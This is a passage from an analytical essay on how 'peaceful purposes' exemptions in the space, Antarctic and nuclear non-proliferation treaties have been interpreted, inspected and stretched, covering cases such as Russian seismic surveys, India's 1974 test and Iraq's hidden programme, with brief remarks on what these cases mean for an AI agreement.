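The Soviet Union began flying its own reconnaissance satellites in 1962 and dropped its objection to American ones the following year. By then, a strict reading of "peaceful purposes" would have outlawed Soviet satellites too. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which largely meant these satellites.

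Photo-reconnaissance satellites were an unusually easy case for the wider reading of "peaceful purposes" because they damaged nothing and helped arms control by letting each side count the other's missiles. But the same reasoning also covers satellites that guide bombs, and it would need only a little stretching to cover satellites that carry them.

### Whether the meaning drifted

The American redefinition came before the Outer Space Treaty, so the negotiators knew about it when they chose their words. They also built on a narrower 1963 agreement to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The Kennedy administration had arranged it mainly to avoid the political problem of Soviet nuclear weapons passing overhead, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. President Johnson then wanted to establish that outer space, unlike airspace,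 was open to everyone without other states' permission. That principle also protected reconnaissance satellites.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty never required orbit to be demilitarised. Its preamble mentions "peaceful purposes", but a preamble only helps in interpreting the articles that follow. Conventional weapons in orbit were lawful from the start, so Article IV has not been loosened to allow them.

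The meaning of "peaceful purposes" drifted because governments kept using the phrase. President Carter's 1978 space policy endorsed peaceful purposes and counted military and intelligence activities among them. Later presidents added similar wording, and by 2020 the policy specifically mentioned self-defence. Grunert, a US Air Force lawyer, concludes that the American definition is too broad to meaningfully constrain American activity. He adds that most spacefaring states have come to accept it, which gives Russian and Chinese forces the same freedom.

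If an AI agreement permitted "scientific" systems without defining the word, the governments with the most to protect could likewise settle on a meaning that suited them before anyone signed.

### Anti-satellite tests and weapons in orbit

China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, the United States did the same in 2008, and Russia followed in 2021. None of these tests broke Article IV. The Russian test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules, according to *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 Lowy Institute commentary.

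The main response has been voluntary. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to run destructive tests of this kind, and about three dozen other countries have made the same pledge. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against. In most of the pledging countries, including the United States, a later government can drop the pledge. In 1985 Congress did bar American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, but the next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

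By the 2020s the two sides had roughly swapped their 1957 positions. Russia and China want a treaty against placing any weapon in orbit. In July 2026 the United States told a United Nations working group that the Outer Space Treaty was "essential and sufficient" and that bans on particular technologies were unworkable. The Lowy Institute commentary suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little. Russia and China have tested missiles against satellites, while the United States is planning a large system of orbital interceptors.

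The Security Council had already divided along these lines in April 2024. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear device for use against satellites. Russia denied this and vetoed the resolution, and China abstained. Both had wanted the text to cover every kind of weapon in space. Russia then proposed its own draft, which failed in May for lack of votes. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit remained in force throughout.

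The American complaint about definitions has some merit. A satellite that can repair another satellite can also disable it, so a ban on weapons in orbit would have to distinguish between two uses of the same machine. A destructive missile test is much easier to identify, which may be why the only widely supported pledge concerns such tests.

On 14 September 2026, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces against "hostile adversary action". *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (Baptista, 2026) calls this the strongest acknowledgement yet by a Pentagon official. Meink would not say what the weapons do or whether they work by physical impact, according to *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (Global Times, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. China's foreign ministry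 responded that it supported the peaceful use of space and opposed turning it into a battlefield. The weapons are compatible with Article IV unless they are weapons of mass destruction, which nobody has alleged.

Golden Dome, the American missile-defence plan that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would go much further. The plan's most disputed part is a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion to develop prototypes. It expects to begin flight tests in 2027, try to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and possibly start buying interceptors in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

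The full system doesn't exist yet and may never be built. Critics say that stopping even ten missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites. Its stated purpose, in the executive order quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, is to "deter—and defend" against attack, which easily fits the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful purposes". China and Russia named the interceptors as a threat in a joint statement in May 2025. An interceptor that can hit a missile in space could probably also hit a satellite, so they have some reason not to rely on the word "defend".

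### What inspectors found in Antarctica

Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, observers may enter any station, examine its equipment, and board ships and aircraft where these load or unload. This right belongs to the 29 Consultative Parties, the states with decision-making powers, and their observers report to the annual treaty meeting. No permanent body oversees compliance, as NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes, so inspections happen when a government chooses to organise them.

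The published results are mostly reassuring. In 2020 Australian observers visited Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, and a new Belarusian station nearby. They found "a high level of compliance" at all the facilities they visited, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. The United States inspected several stations in January 2026, including Australian, Chinese and Indian ones. Members welcomed its report at their meeting in Hiroshima that May, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Such a welcome is a diplomatic courtesy and doesn't reveal what the inspectors found.

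Inspections are also rare. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* reports that 30 nations operate 76 stations, and describes only the tenth Australian inspection programme since 1963. Molodezhnaya, a Russian station, had gone 37 years without a ground inspection before the 2020 visit. Soyuz, another Russian station, had its first inspection in 2010. In 2017 members were still discussing what to do about the facilities that no observer had visited since 1998. A government planning a secret installation might have accepted such a risk of discovery, so the clean record is only moderate evidence that nothing was hidden. It is stronger evidence that there were no large secret bases, because these need runways, fuel depots and supply ships that are hard to conceal.

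Article I is harder to apply to satellite ground stations. It permits the use of military equipment for science, but it doesn't mention scientific equipment that armed forces also use. Antarctica suits these stations because satellites in polar orbit pass near the pole on every circuit. The stations handle weather, imaging and navigation data, which armed forces can use as easily as scientists can. Critics have raised this concern about Norwegian and Chinese stations.

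An inspector can photograph an antenna but can't tell from it who will receive the data. The military use of these stations therefore remains an allegation, and another visit would probably not settle it. If members have quietly come to tolerate such use, this would be the clearest case of drift under Article I.

### Russian surveys and the mining ban

A second exemption in Antarctica comes from the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which governments signed in Madrid in 1991 and took effect in 1998. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The Antarctic Treaty's members had earlier negotiated an agreement to regulate mining, but it never took effect because Australia and France led a decision not to ratify it, according to the shipping news site MarineLink. That agreement defined prospecting to include geophysical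 surveys aimed at finding areas with mineral potential, but the Madrid Protocol has no such definition.

Russia's state geological company, Rosgeo, has surveyed 4.5 million square kilometres of the Southern Ocean for oil and gas, according to *The Empire strikes ice* (2025), an article in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick. That is more than half the area of Australia. Rosgeo's polar subsidiary has sent ships almost every year since the mining ban took effect and maintains that the work is legitimate science.

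Some of the evidence comes from Russia's own report to the Hiroshima meeting, which listed seismic, magnetic and gravity surveys by the ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* in 2024–25, off a stretch of coast that no country claims. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) compares these surveys with the minutes of a 2019 meeting at the subsidiary. The minutes describe almost identical surveys between the same two seas and give that season's objective as assessing Antarctica's "mineral resource potential". The company's expedition diaries since 2018 contain nearly 20 references to the sector's potential for oil, gas or other minerals.

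These documents are strong evidence of purpose because the operator wrote them, but they don't quite prove a breach. Geologists also use seismic surveys to study how the continent formed, and the words "other than scientific research" seem to allow at least some research into minerals. Yet if estimating how much oil lies under the seabed counts as research, the ban prohibits little before drilling starts. It is unclear from the Madrid Protocol's text which reading is right.

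The evidence is less direct for the separate charge that the ship concealed its voyage. Its tracking signal placed it in the Baltic during the season when Russia reports it was in the Antarctic, and the Estonian Navy believed it had not left Russian waters since May 2024. Daily Maverick infers that the crew faked the signal, and an Estonian official had confirmed one earlier case of false data, from September 2024. allAfrica's *Hold My Vodka* (2026) reports that the ship appeared to move at 97 knots in June 2026, after the journalists had sent Rosgeo their questions.

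No survey ship can travel at that speed, so false signals are likely. The motive is less clear. The United States had sanctioned the *Karpinsky* in February 2024, so its operator had a reason to hide its movements even if the research was genuine.

Inspectors could do little about any of this because they have the right to board a ship only where it loads or unloads in Antarctica, and a survey vessel can spend a season at sea without doing either.

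Other governments have objected, though mildly. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, reaffirmed the mining ban in 2023. In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, accused Russia of violating international law, according to allAfrica's *US Senate Chair*. But the annual meeting decides by unanimity, so Russia can block any finding against itself. At the Hiroshima meeting, Russia and China blocked special protection for emperor penguins, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*.

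A state could instead take Russia to arbitration, which the Madrid Protocol allows for disputes about the mining ban. None appears to have tried, so no tribunal has interpreted "scientific research" in the Madrid Protocol, as the International Court of Justice did for whaling.

Other states have not adopted Russia's reading, so this is still more a contested practice than an accepted change in the treaty's meaning. But Russia has acted on that reading for almost three decades, and the treaty's other members have not stopped it.

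### Why the phrase held better on the ice

The wording explains part of the difference. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty bans military bases by name, including any that could be called "peaceful" in the sense of non-aggressive, so the argument Gore made in 1962 is hard to apply there. A government that wanted the stricter reading for orbit could cite only a preamble.

But states chose that wording knowing what they would have to give up. In 1959 neither superpower depended on Antarctica for its defence. The continent still had some strategic importance, since seven states claimed parts of it and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. A ban on military activity there removed a possible cause of conflict without requiring any state to give up much. The same ban in orbit would have deprived the United States of its best view of Soviet missiles.

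The 1967 rules for the Moon support this explanation. The negotiators accepted the strict Antarctic wording for the Moon, where nobody had a military programme, but in the same article they left orbit open to conventional weapons. Carelessness or a general dislike of clear rules would not easily explain this difference. However, no state has yet built a base on the Moon, so the strict wording has not been tested under pressure there.

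Inspection probably mattered less than either the wording or the low military value, because it is rare. But it gave governments an easy way to check a rumour, and it works well with a text that bans visible things such as bases and weapons tests. Lodge's 1957 plan would have put inspectors at launch sites, where they could have recognised a warhead but would have had more trouble with a camera suited to both mapping and military use.

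The mining ban is a useful comparison because it applies on the same continent, to much the same states and under the same inspectors. Its exemption depends on an undefined word, and the seabed may contain something valuable. The mining ban is under more strain than the military ban, and members can request a review of it from 2048. No government has yet found a military use for Antarctica valuable enough to put Article I under similar pressure, though satellite ground stations probably come closest.

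## The right to civil nuclear technology, 1953 to 1990

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also permits activities for "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. But the NPT covers a whole industry and provides for regular inspections, which the Antarctic and space treaties do not. Article IV protects members' right to develop civil nuclear energy, and governments still disagree about whether that right includes uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing, which can also produce bomb material. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor it had received for peaceful use.

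### Atoms for Peace

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to 3 or 4 per cent for ordinary reactor fuel, or to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside any reactor that burns uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel. A state with either kind of plant has completed the hardest step towards a weapon.

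The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan, argued that inspectors could not make nationally owned enrichment or reprocessing plants safe, because governments could turn them to military use and rivals would expect them to. The plan therefore called for international ownership, an idea the United States gave up after the Soviet Union refused.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency, which would help other countries use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that its assistance was used only for peaceful purposes. The shared stock of material stayed small, and suppliers mostly dealt directly with recipients.

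The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained in a 1976 critique of this policy that the world had come to rely on inspecting dangerous plants owned by governments, the same scheme that the planners of 1946 had called unworkable (reprinted in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Sokolski, 2010).

In the same collection, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, explains why Washington accepted the risk. Many experts believed that plutonium from power reactors was nearly useless for bombs, because long use in a reactor contaminates it with plutonium-240. The 1946 report had raised this hope, which proved false. Officials also thought that enrichment cost too much for almost anyone to copy, and they cared less about small arsenals than about the Soviet one. In 1957 the American delegate Harold Stassen told the United Nations that the large arsenals of other states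 would deter anyone who diverted enough material for a few weapons.

The officials saw the danger. American intelligence estimated that same year that up to ten countries could make a few nuclear weapons within a decade through their civil programmes, possibly by secretly diverting plutonium from inspected power plants.

### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons, and three articles set out their obligations and the rights they keep.

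- Article II of the NPT forbids them to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or to seek help in making them.
- Article III of the NPT requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also requires every member to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards.
- Article IV of the NPT states that nothing in the treaty affects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with articles I and II". Its second paragraph commits all members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

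Article I of the NPT, which Article IV mentions, forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else get the bomb.

Article IV of the NPT is a generous exemption. It sets no limit on how much plutonium or enriched uranium a member may hold, and the permission doesn't expire. Each member decides which civil facilities it needs. But a member can't exempt itself from checks, as a whaling government could, because Article III assigns the checks to an international agency.

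Article II of the NPT doesn't define "manufacture". William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, gave the usual test, which is based on purpose. Evidence that an activity was meant to produce an explosive device would tend to show a violation, and so would making parts that have no other use. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle the question. As with other rules that depend on purpose, a state can do a lot of work before anyone can prove what it is for.

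### Does the right include enrichment and reprocessing?

On the broad reading, a member may build any civil nuclear facility, including enrichment and reprocessing plants, as long as it places the facility under safeguards and does not use it to make weapons. The best evidence for this reading is Foster's testimony to the US Senate, which Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) quotes. Foster said that "neither uranium enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material" for a peaceful programme would violate Article II of the NPT if it was under safeguards. He said the same of reactors fuelled with plutonium.

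Foster's testimony carries unusual weight because the United States and the Soviet Union had jointly drafted the treaty. Goodman adds in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026) that American diplomats told other governments the same thing about enrichment during the negotiations. Switzerland also stated at the time that the treaty would not prohibit transfers of civil enrichment or reprocessing technology, and according to Ford, nobody seems to have contradicted this statement.

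Many developing countries go further and claim access to other states' technology. At the 2005 review conference, one of the meetings that NPT members hold every five years, Cuba called export controls on nuclear goods a violation of the treaty. Iran has taken the most extreme position. In 2009 it called Article IV the "very foundation" of the NPT, argued that allegations of non-compliance should not limit a member's rights, and claimed compensation for the effects of export controls.

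The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, has been more careful. Its 2006 summit affirmed the right to nuclear energy in conformity with Articles I, II and III of the NPT, so it accepted safeguards as a condition. NPT members had used the same wording at their 2000 review conference, although Article IV mentions only Articles I and II.

The negotiating record gives little support to the idea that states have a right to other countries' technology. Mexico proposed a duty for nuclear powers to help others according to their ability, and Italy proposed a right to obtain nuclear material. Spain wanted the text to mention "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". The negotiators adopted none of these proposals, and they also rejected Romania's proposal to call the right "absolute". The word "possible" in "fullest possible exchange" therefore probably leaves suppliers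 free to refuse. Ford (2005) argued this in *NPT Article IV* when he presented the American position to the 2005 review conference.

However, these rejected amendments mostly concern suppliers' obligations. They don't show that members are forbidden to build enrichment plants on their own, which is the harder question.

Supporters of the narrow reading argue that it may not, at least in some circumstances. Wohlstetter and his colleagues wrote in 1979 that the NPT is "a treaty against proliferation, not for nuclear development". In their view, no sensible government would promise to hand over material within days of use in a bomb in return for a promise that the recipient could revoke. (Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice.) Robert Zarate, another contributor to Sokolski's collection, turned the argument into three conditions. A civil activity has protection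 only if it

- brings a real economic benefit;
- carries a low risk of spreading weapons;
- is one that the IAEA can effectively safeguard.

Of the three conditions, economic benefit or need has the weakest legal basis. Zarate derives it from the preamble, which says that the "benefits" of nuclear technology should be available to all members, and from the words "without discrimination". He infers that suppliers may withhold a technology if they provide its benefits another way. But a clause that forbids discrimination is an odd basis for letting some members enrich uranium and not others, and nothing in Article IV requires a civil programme to make money.

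Zarate's other two conditions have more support. Article IV of the NPT mentions Articles I and II, and safeguards would have little point if they could not detect a diversion in time. Zarate also quotes British, Swedish and Burmese delegates who treated the production of bomb material as the decisive step towards a weapon. But they spoke between 1962 and 1966, before the first draft of Article IV appeared in August 1967, so their statements are better evidence of the negotiators' worries than of what they agreed.

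Henry Sokolski, who edited the collection, concludes in The New Atlantis' *The Untapped Potential of the NPT* (2010) that NPT members without nuclear weapons should not make nuclear fuel where inspectors cannot reliably detect its diversion in time for other states to respond. He acknowledges that most foreign ministries disagree and that the 2010 review conference reaffirmed the broad right.

Ford, who prefers the narrow reading, concedes that the treaty's words allow either. He also doubts the stronger claim that the NPT bans every activity inspectors can't safeguard, because the drafters could have written such a ban if they had wanted one. He reads Article IV as committing members to share benefits while leaving decisions about particular technologies to policy. American officials haven't always agreed. In 2005 Ford told the review conference that the treaty was "silent" on a right to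 the full range of fuel technology, but in 2007 the US Energy Department wrote that all members retained the right to enrich and reprocess for peaceful purposes.

The vagueness seems to have been deliberate. Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, argue that the drafters knew about enrichment and reprocessing and left them out so that both groups of states could present the text at home as a victory. On balance, the evidence supports the broad reading on what a member may build under safeguards and the narrow reading on what suppliers may refuse to sell. Governments have behaved roughly this way too. Ford said in 2005 that more than 170 members had chosen to do without enrichment and reprocessing. But when President Bush asked states in 2004 to give up the option formally in return for assured fuel supplies, Australia, Canada, South Africa and Argentina were among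 those that refused.

### Safeguards before 1991

Safeguards work much like a bank audit. Each facility keeps accounts of its nuclear material, the government reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with what they count and measure. They use cameras and seals to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. For a given period, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

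Nuclear material is easy to account for at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. At a reprocessing or enrichment plant, the material is a liquid, powder or gas, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be off by 50 kilograms even if nobody has stolen anything.

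The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb. Safeguards under the NPT are meant to provide "timely detection" of a diversion of that size, and the risk of early detection should also deter governments from trying. The Agency's safeguards glossary gives the following figures.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
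|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | same as separated plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The 50 kilograms in the example are thus about six significant quantities. According to The New Atlantis, plants under IAEA monitoring in Japan and Britain failed to account for hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable material. Accounting alone therefore could not rule out diversion, although the discrepancies do not show that any took place.

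The one-month detection goal for separated plutonium is also longer than a state would need to make the material into a bomb, so an inspector could meet the goal and still discover the loss too late. Detection only helps if other governments still have time to act, as the 1946 report had insisted. Wohlstetter concluded that nobody can effectively safeguard material that is days or hours from use in a weapon, however good the inspectors are.

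By Wohlstetter's count, the United States sent Japan 104 kilograms of separated plutonium and West Germany 349 kilograms between mid-1968 and spring 1976, all for research. That is about 13 significant quantities for Japan and 44 for West Germany. Neither country built a bomb, and both had American protection and strong reasons not to. But the exports greatly shortened the time each would have needed to build one, and they broke no rules.

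Before 1991, undeclared sites were a larger gap in safeguards than measurement error. The standard agreement for NPT members covered all nuclear material in a country, but in practice inspectors visited the sites the government had declared and checked the amounts it had reported. The International Atomic Energy Agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but had not used this power to search for undeclared sites. A government could therefore keep accurate accounts at its declared reactor and build a secret programme nearby, as Iraq's case revealed in 1991.

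Safeguards covered even less in states outside the NPT. These states accepted them only on particular facilities or shipments, usually because a supplier required them, and early suppliers did not always do so.

### India's explosion in 1974

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The reactor had no IAEA safeguards. India built its own reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it used that plutonium in an underground nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert.

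India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. Canada and the United States had repeatedly told India in the previous decade that they did not regard any nuclear explosive as exclusively peaceful, but the original agreements did not say so. According to Wohlstetter, American officials at first tried to hide that India had used American heavy water, and argued that India had broken only Canada's interpretation of the promise.

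India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate it. But civil assistance had directly supplied equipment for a weapons capability. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the case, observed that a government can move closer to a bomb for years through civil projects without ever deciding to build one, perhaps while sincerely denying that it will. India had a large scientific establishment and might have reached the same point without Canada's reactor, though probably later.

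The supplier countries reacted more firmly than the NPT's members as a whole. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1974 and published common export guidelines in 1977, as Goodman recounts. The guidelines go beyond the treaty's requirements and put stricter controls on enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Suppliers also began to block individual sales. American pressure stopped France from selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan. But West Germany went ahead with a deal to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Japan had already bought a French reprocessing plant without American objection. South Korea complained about the difference in treatment.

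The Nuclear Suppliers Group narrowed what countries could obtain in practice under Article IV of the NPT, though the article's text did not change. Developing countries have objected ever since that a group they did not join decides what they may buy. Goodman, a former American official, replies that there is little evidence that the controls have held back civil nuclear energy, and points out that the number of countries using nuclear power rose from six in 1968 to 31. That total does not show how many states wanted fuel plants and could not get them. The suppliers also made an exception to their own rules to allow civil nuclear trade with India, after a 2005 agreement between Washington and New Delhi.

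### Peaceful nuclear explosions

India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term sounds stranger now than it would have in the 1960s, when Soviet and American engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to uncover mineral deposits. Brazil, India, Nigeria and Switzerland wanted the NPT to make the technology available to everyone. But a device built for excavation could also destroy a city, so inspectors could not distinguish it from a weapon.

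Article V of the NPT solved this by sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without sharing the technology. Members without nuclear weapons could not own nuclear explosives. If one of them wanted to dig a canal, for example, a nuclear-weapon state would carry out the explosion under international observation, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research and development. An AI agreement could similarly give members a powerful scientific system's answers without giving them the system.

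Nobody ever used the arrangement. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions on its own territory between 1965 and 1988, but interest faded elsewhere once engineers had worked out how much it would cost to clean up the radioactive debris. India's test had also made all such explosions suspect. In 1995 a committee of the NPT's review conference recorded that the IAEA had received no requests for the service and that the expected benefits had "not materialized". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. It has not entered into force, but most governments now treat any nuclear explosion as unacceptable.

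Article V of the NPT still stands as written in 1968, but the peaceful nuclear explosions it permitted ended because nobody needed them and other states no longer believed in them. Sokolski and Zarate take this as a precedent for narrowing Article IV in the same way. The precedent is limited because no industry depended on peaceful explosions, whereas enrichment plants fuel most of the world's power reactors. Closing the Article V exemption therefore caused almost no disruption. Article V had also always denied the devices to members without nuclear weapons, so no one had to give up an existing facility.

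### Does civil assistance lead to weapons programmes?

Only three more countries tested a nuclear device in the 22 years after Britain's first test in 1952. Early forecasts had assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so, and an American study from around 1960 suggested that there might be ten new nuclear powers within five years. Wohlstetter argued that the forecasters had looked at technical ability and neglected political will, which alliances and security guarantees had weakened.

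Two political scientists have since tested the connection statistically and reached different conclusions. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, controlling for other likely causes such as wealth and military disputes. Countries that had received more civil assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He argues that civil aid trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a worried government.

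Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), looked instead at whether a country had a nuclear energy programme. He found that countries with one had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that these programmes increase technical ability, but argues that they also have political effects that make proliferation less likely. They attract foreign attention, so other states are more likely to notice a parallel weapons effort. They also make a country depend on imported fuel and equipment, so it has more to lose from sanctions.

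The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for research reactors and training, while Miller studies power generation. India's plutonium came from a research reactor that produced no electricity and that India could keep running without foreign fuel. That kind of aid gives a government nuclear skills without the dependence that Miller describes.

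Weapons programmes are also rare, so recoding a handful of countries can change either study's result. If a country's chance of starting a programme in a given year is 0.5 per cent and civil aid doubles it, the chance is still only 1 per cent. Cause and effect are hard to separate too, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor.

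## Civil nuclear programmes and hidden weapons work, 1991 to 2026

Since 1991 the IAEA's governing board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of their safeguards agreements. Of these six states, only North Korea went on to build a bomb. The role of civil programmes varied widely between such cases, though the statistical studies of civil aid treat them alike. Iraq's civil programme supplied the staff for a covert weapons programme and nearly supplied its bomb material, while Libya's contributed almost nothing. Iran hid its early work and later came close to producing bomb material while inspectors watched.

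### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and placed its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, under safeguards. After Israel bombed a French-built reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment programme. It relied mainly on calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology.

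After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found a calutron plant at Tarmiya, a second under construction, a centrifuge programme and a site for designing the bomb. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with calutron parts. Iraq was probably still a few years from enriching enough uranium for a weapon.

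Safeguards failed to detect Iraq's weapons work even though the inspectors did their job correctly. In November 1990 they counted the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha and found all of it in place. But Iraqi scientists were doing weapons work elsewhere on the site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. Inspectors had counted this fuel, but they came only about twice a year, so Iraq might have finished extracting the uranium between visits if the war had not interrupted it. The IAEA learned of the plan in 1995, after the official in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes defected.

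Iraq's civil nuclear programme helped conceal its weapons programme and provided skills for it, since the same atomic energy commission employed the scientists for both. The civil programme supplied less of the equipment, because Iraq built the calutrons itself, largely with machine tools and materials it had bought abroad, supposedly for ordinary industry. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its controls to such dual-use goods.

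### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It requires governments to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places.

- The government must report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, trade in specialised nuclear equipment, and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site.
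- Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site.
- Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to a laboratory. A few microscopic particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium in the room, and to what level.

Before 1992, the rules required a government to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could lawfully build an enrichment plant in secret for years. That year, the board asked governments to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it.

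South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in 2004 and required wider declarations about its nuclear work. These led it to disclose that its scientists had secretly used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent.

The Additional Protocol limits where inspectors can search. They normally need a question to resolve, and the host government can shield commercial secrets. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not, and Iran has applied one only for limited periods.

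### North Korea and Libya

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. The inspectors checked this by measuring the proportion of americium in plutonium samples, which shows when the plutonium was separated because americium slowly builds up afterwards. The samples from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, pointed to at least three separations over several years, so North Korea might have been hiding plutonium.

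In 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, but then suspended the withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor. When that deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors who were guarding some 8,000 spent fuel rods. It withdrew from the NPT in January 2003, extracted the plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in 2006. Other members still don't recognise the withdrawal as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

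The civil label gave North Korea some cover. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists, but North Korea itself built the reactor that made its plutonium, using a published British design, and described it as a power station. Safeguards detected North Korea's false declaration, unlike Iraq's, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

Libya's covert programme depended instead on the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. From the mid-1990s Libya bought centrifuges, parts for thousands more, and documents describing a weapon design. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted, and Libya gave up the programme that December. Some scientists had trained at Libya's small Soviet research reactor, but the reactor supplied neither the equipment nor cover for the purchases.

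In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Urenco's plants have operated under inspection for decades, but checking the amount of uranium can't prevent employees from copying designs.

### Iran's undeclared sites

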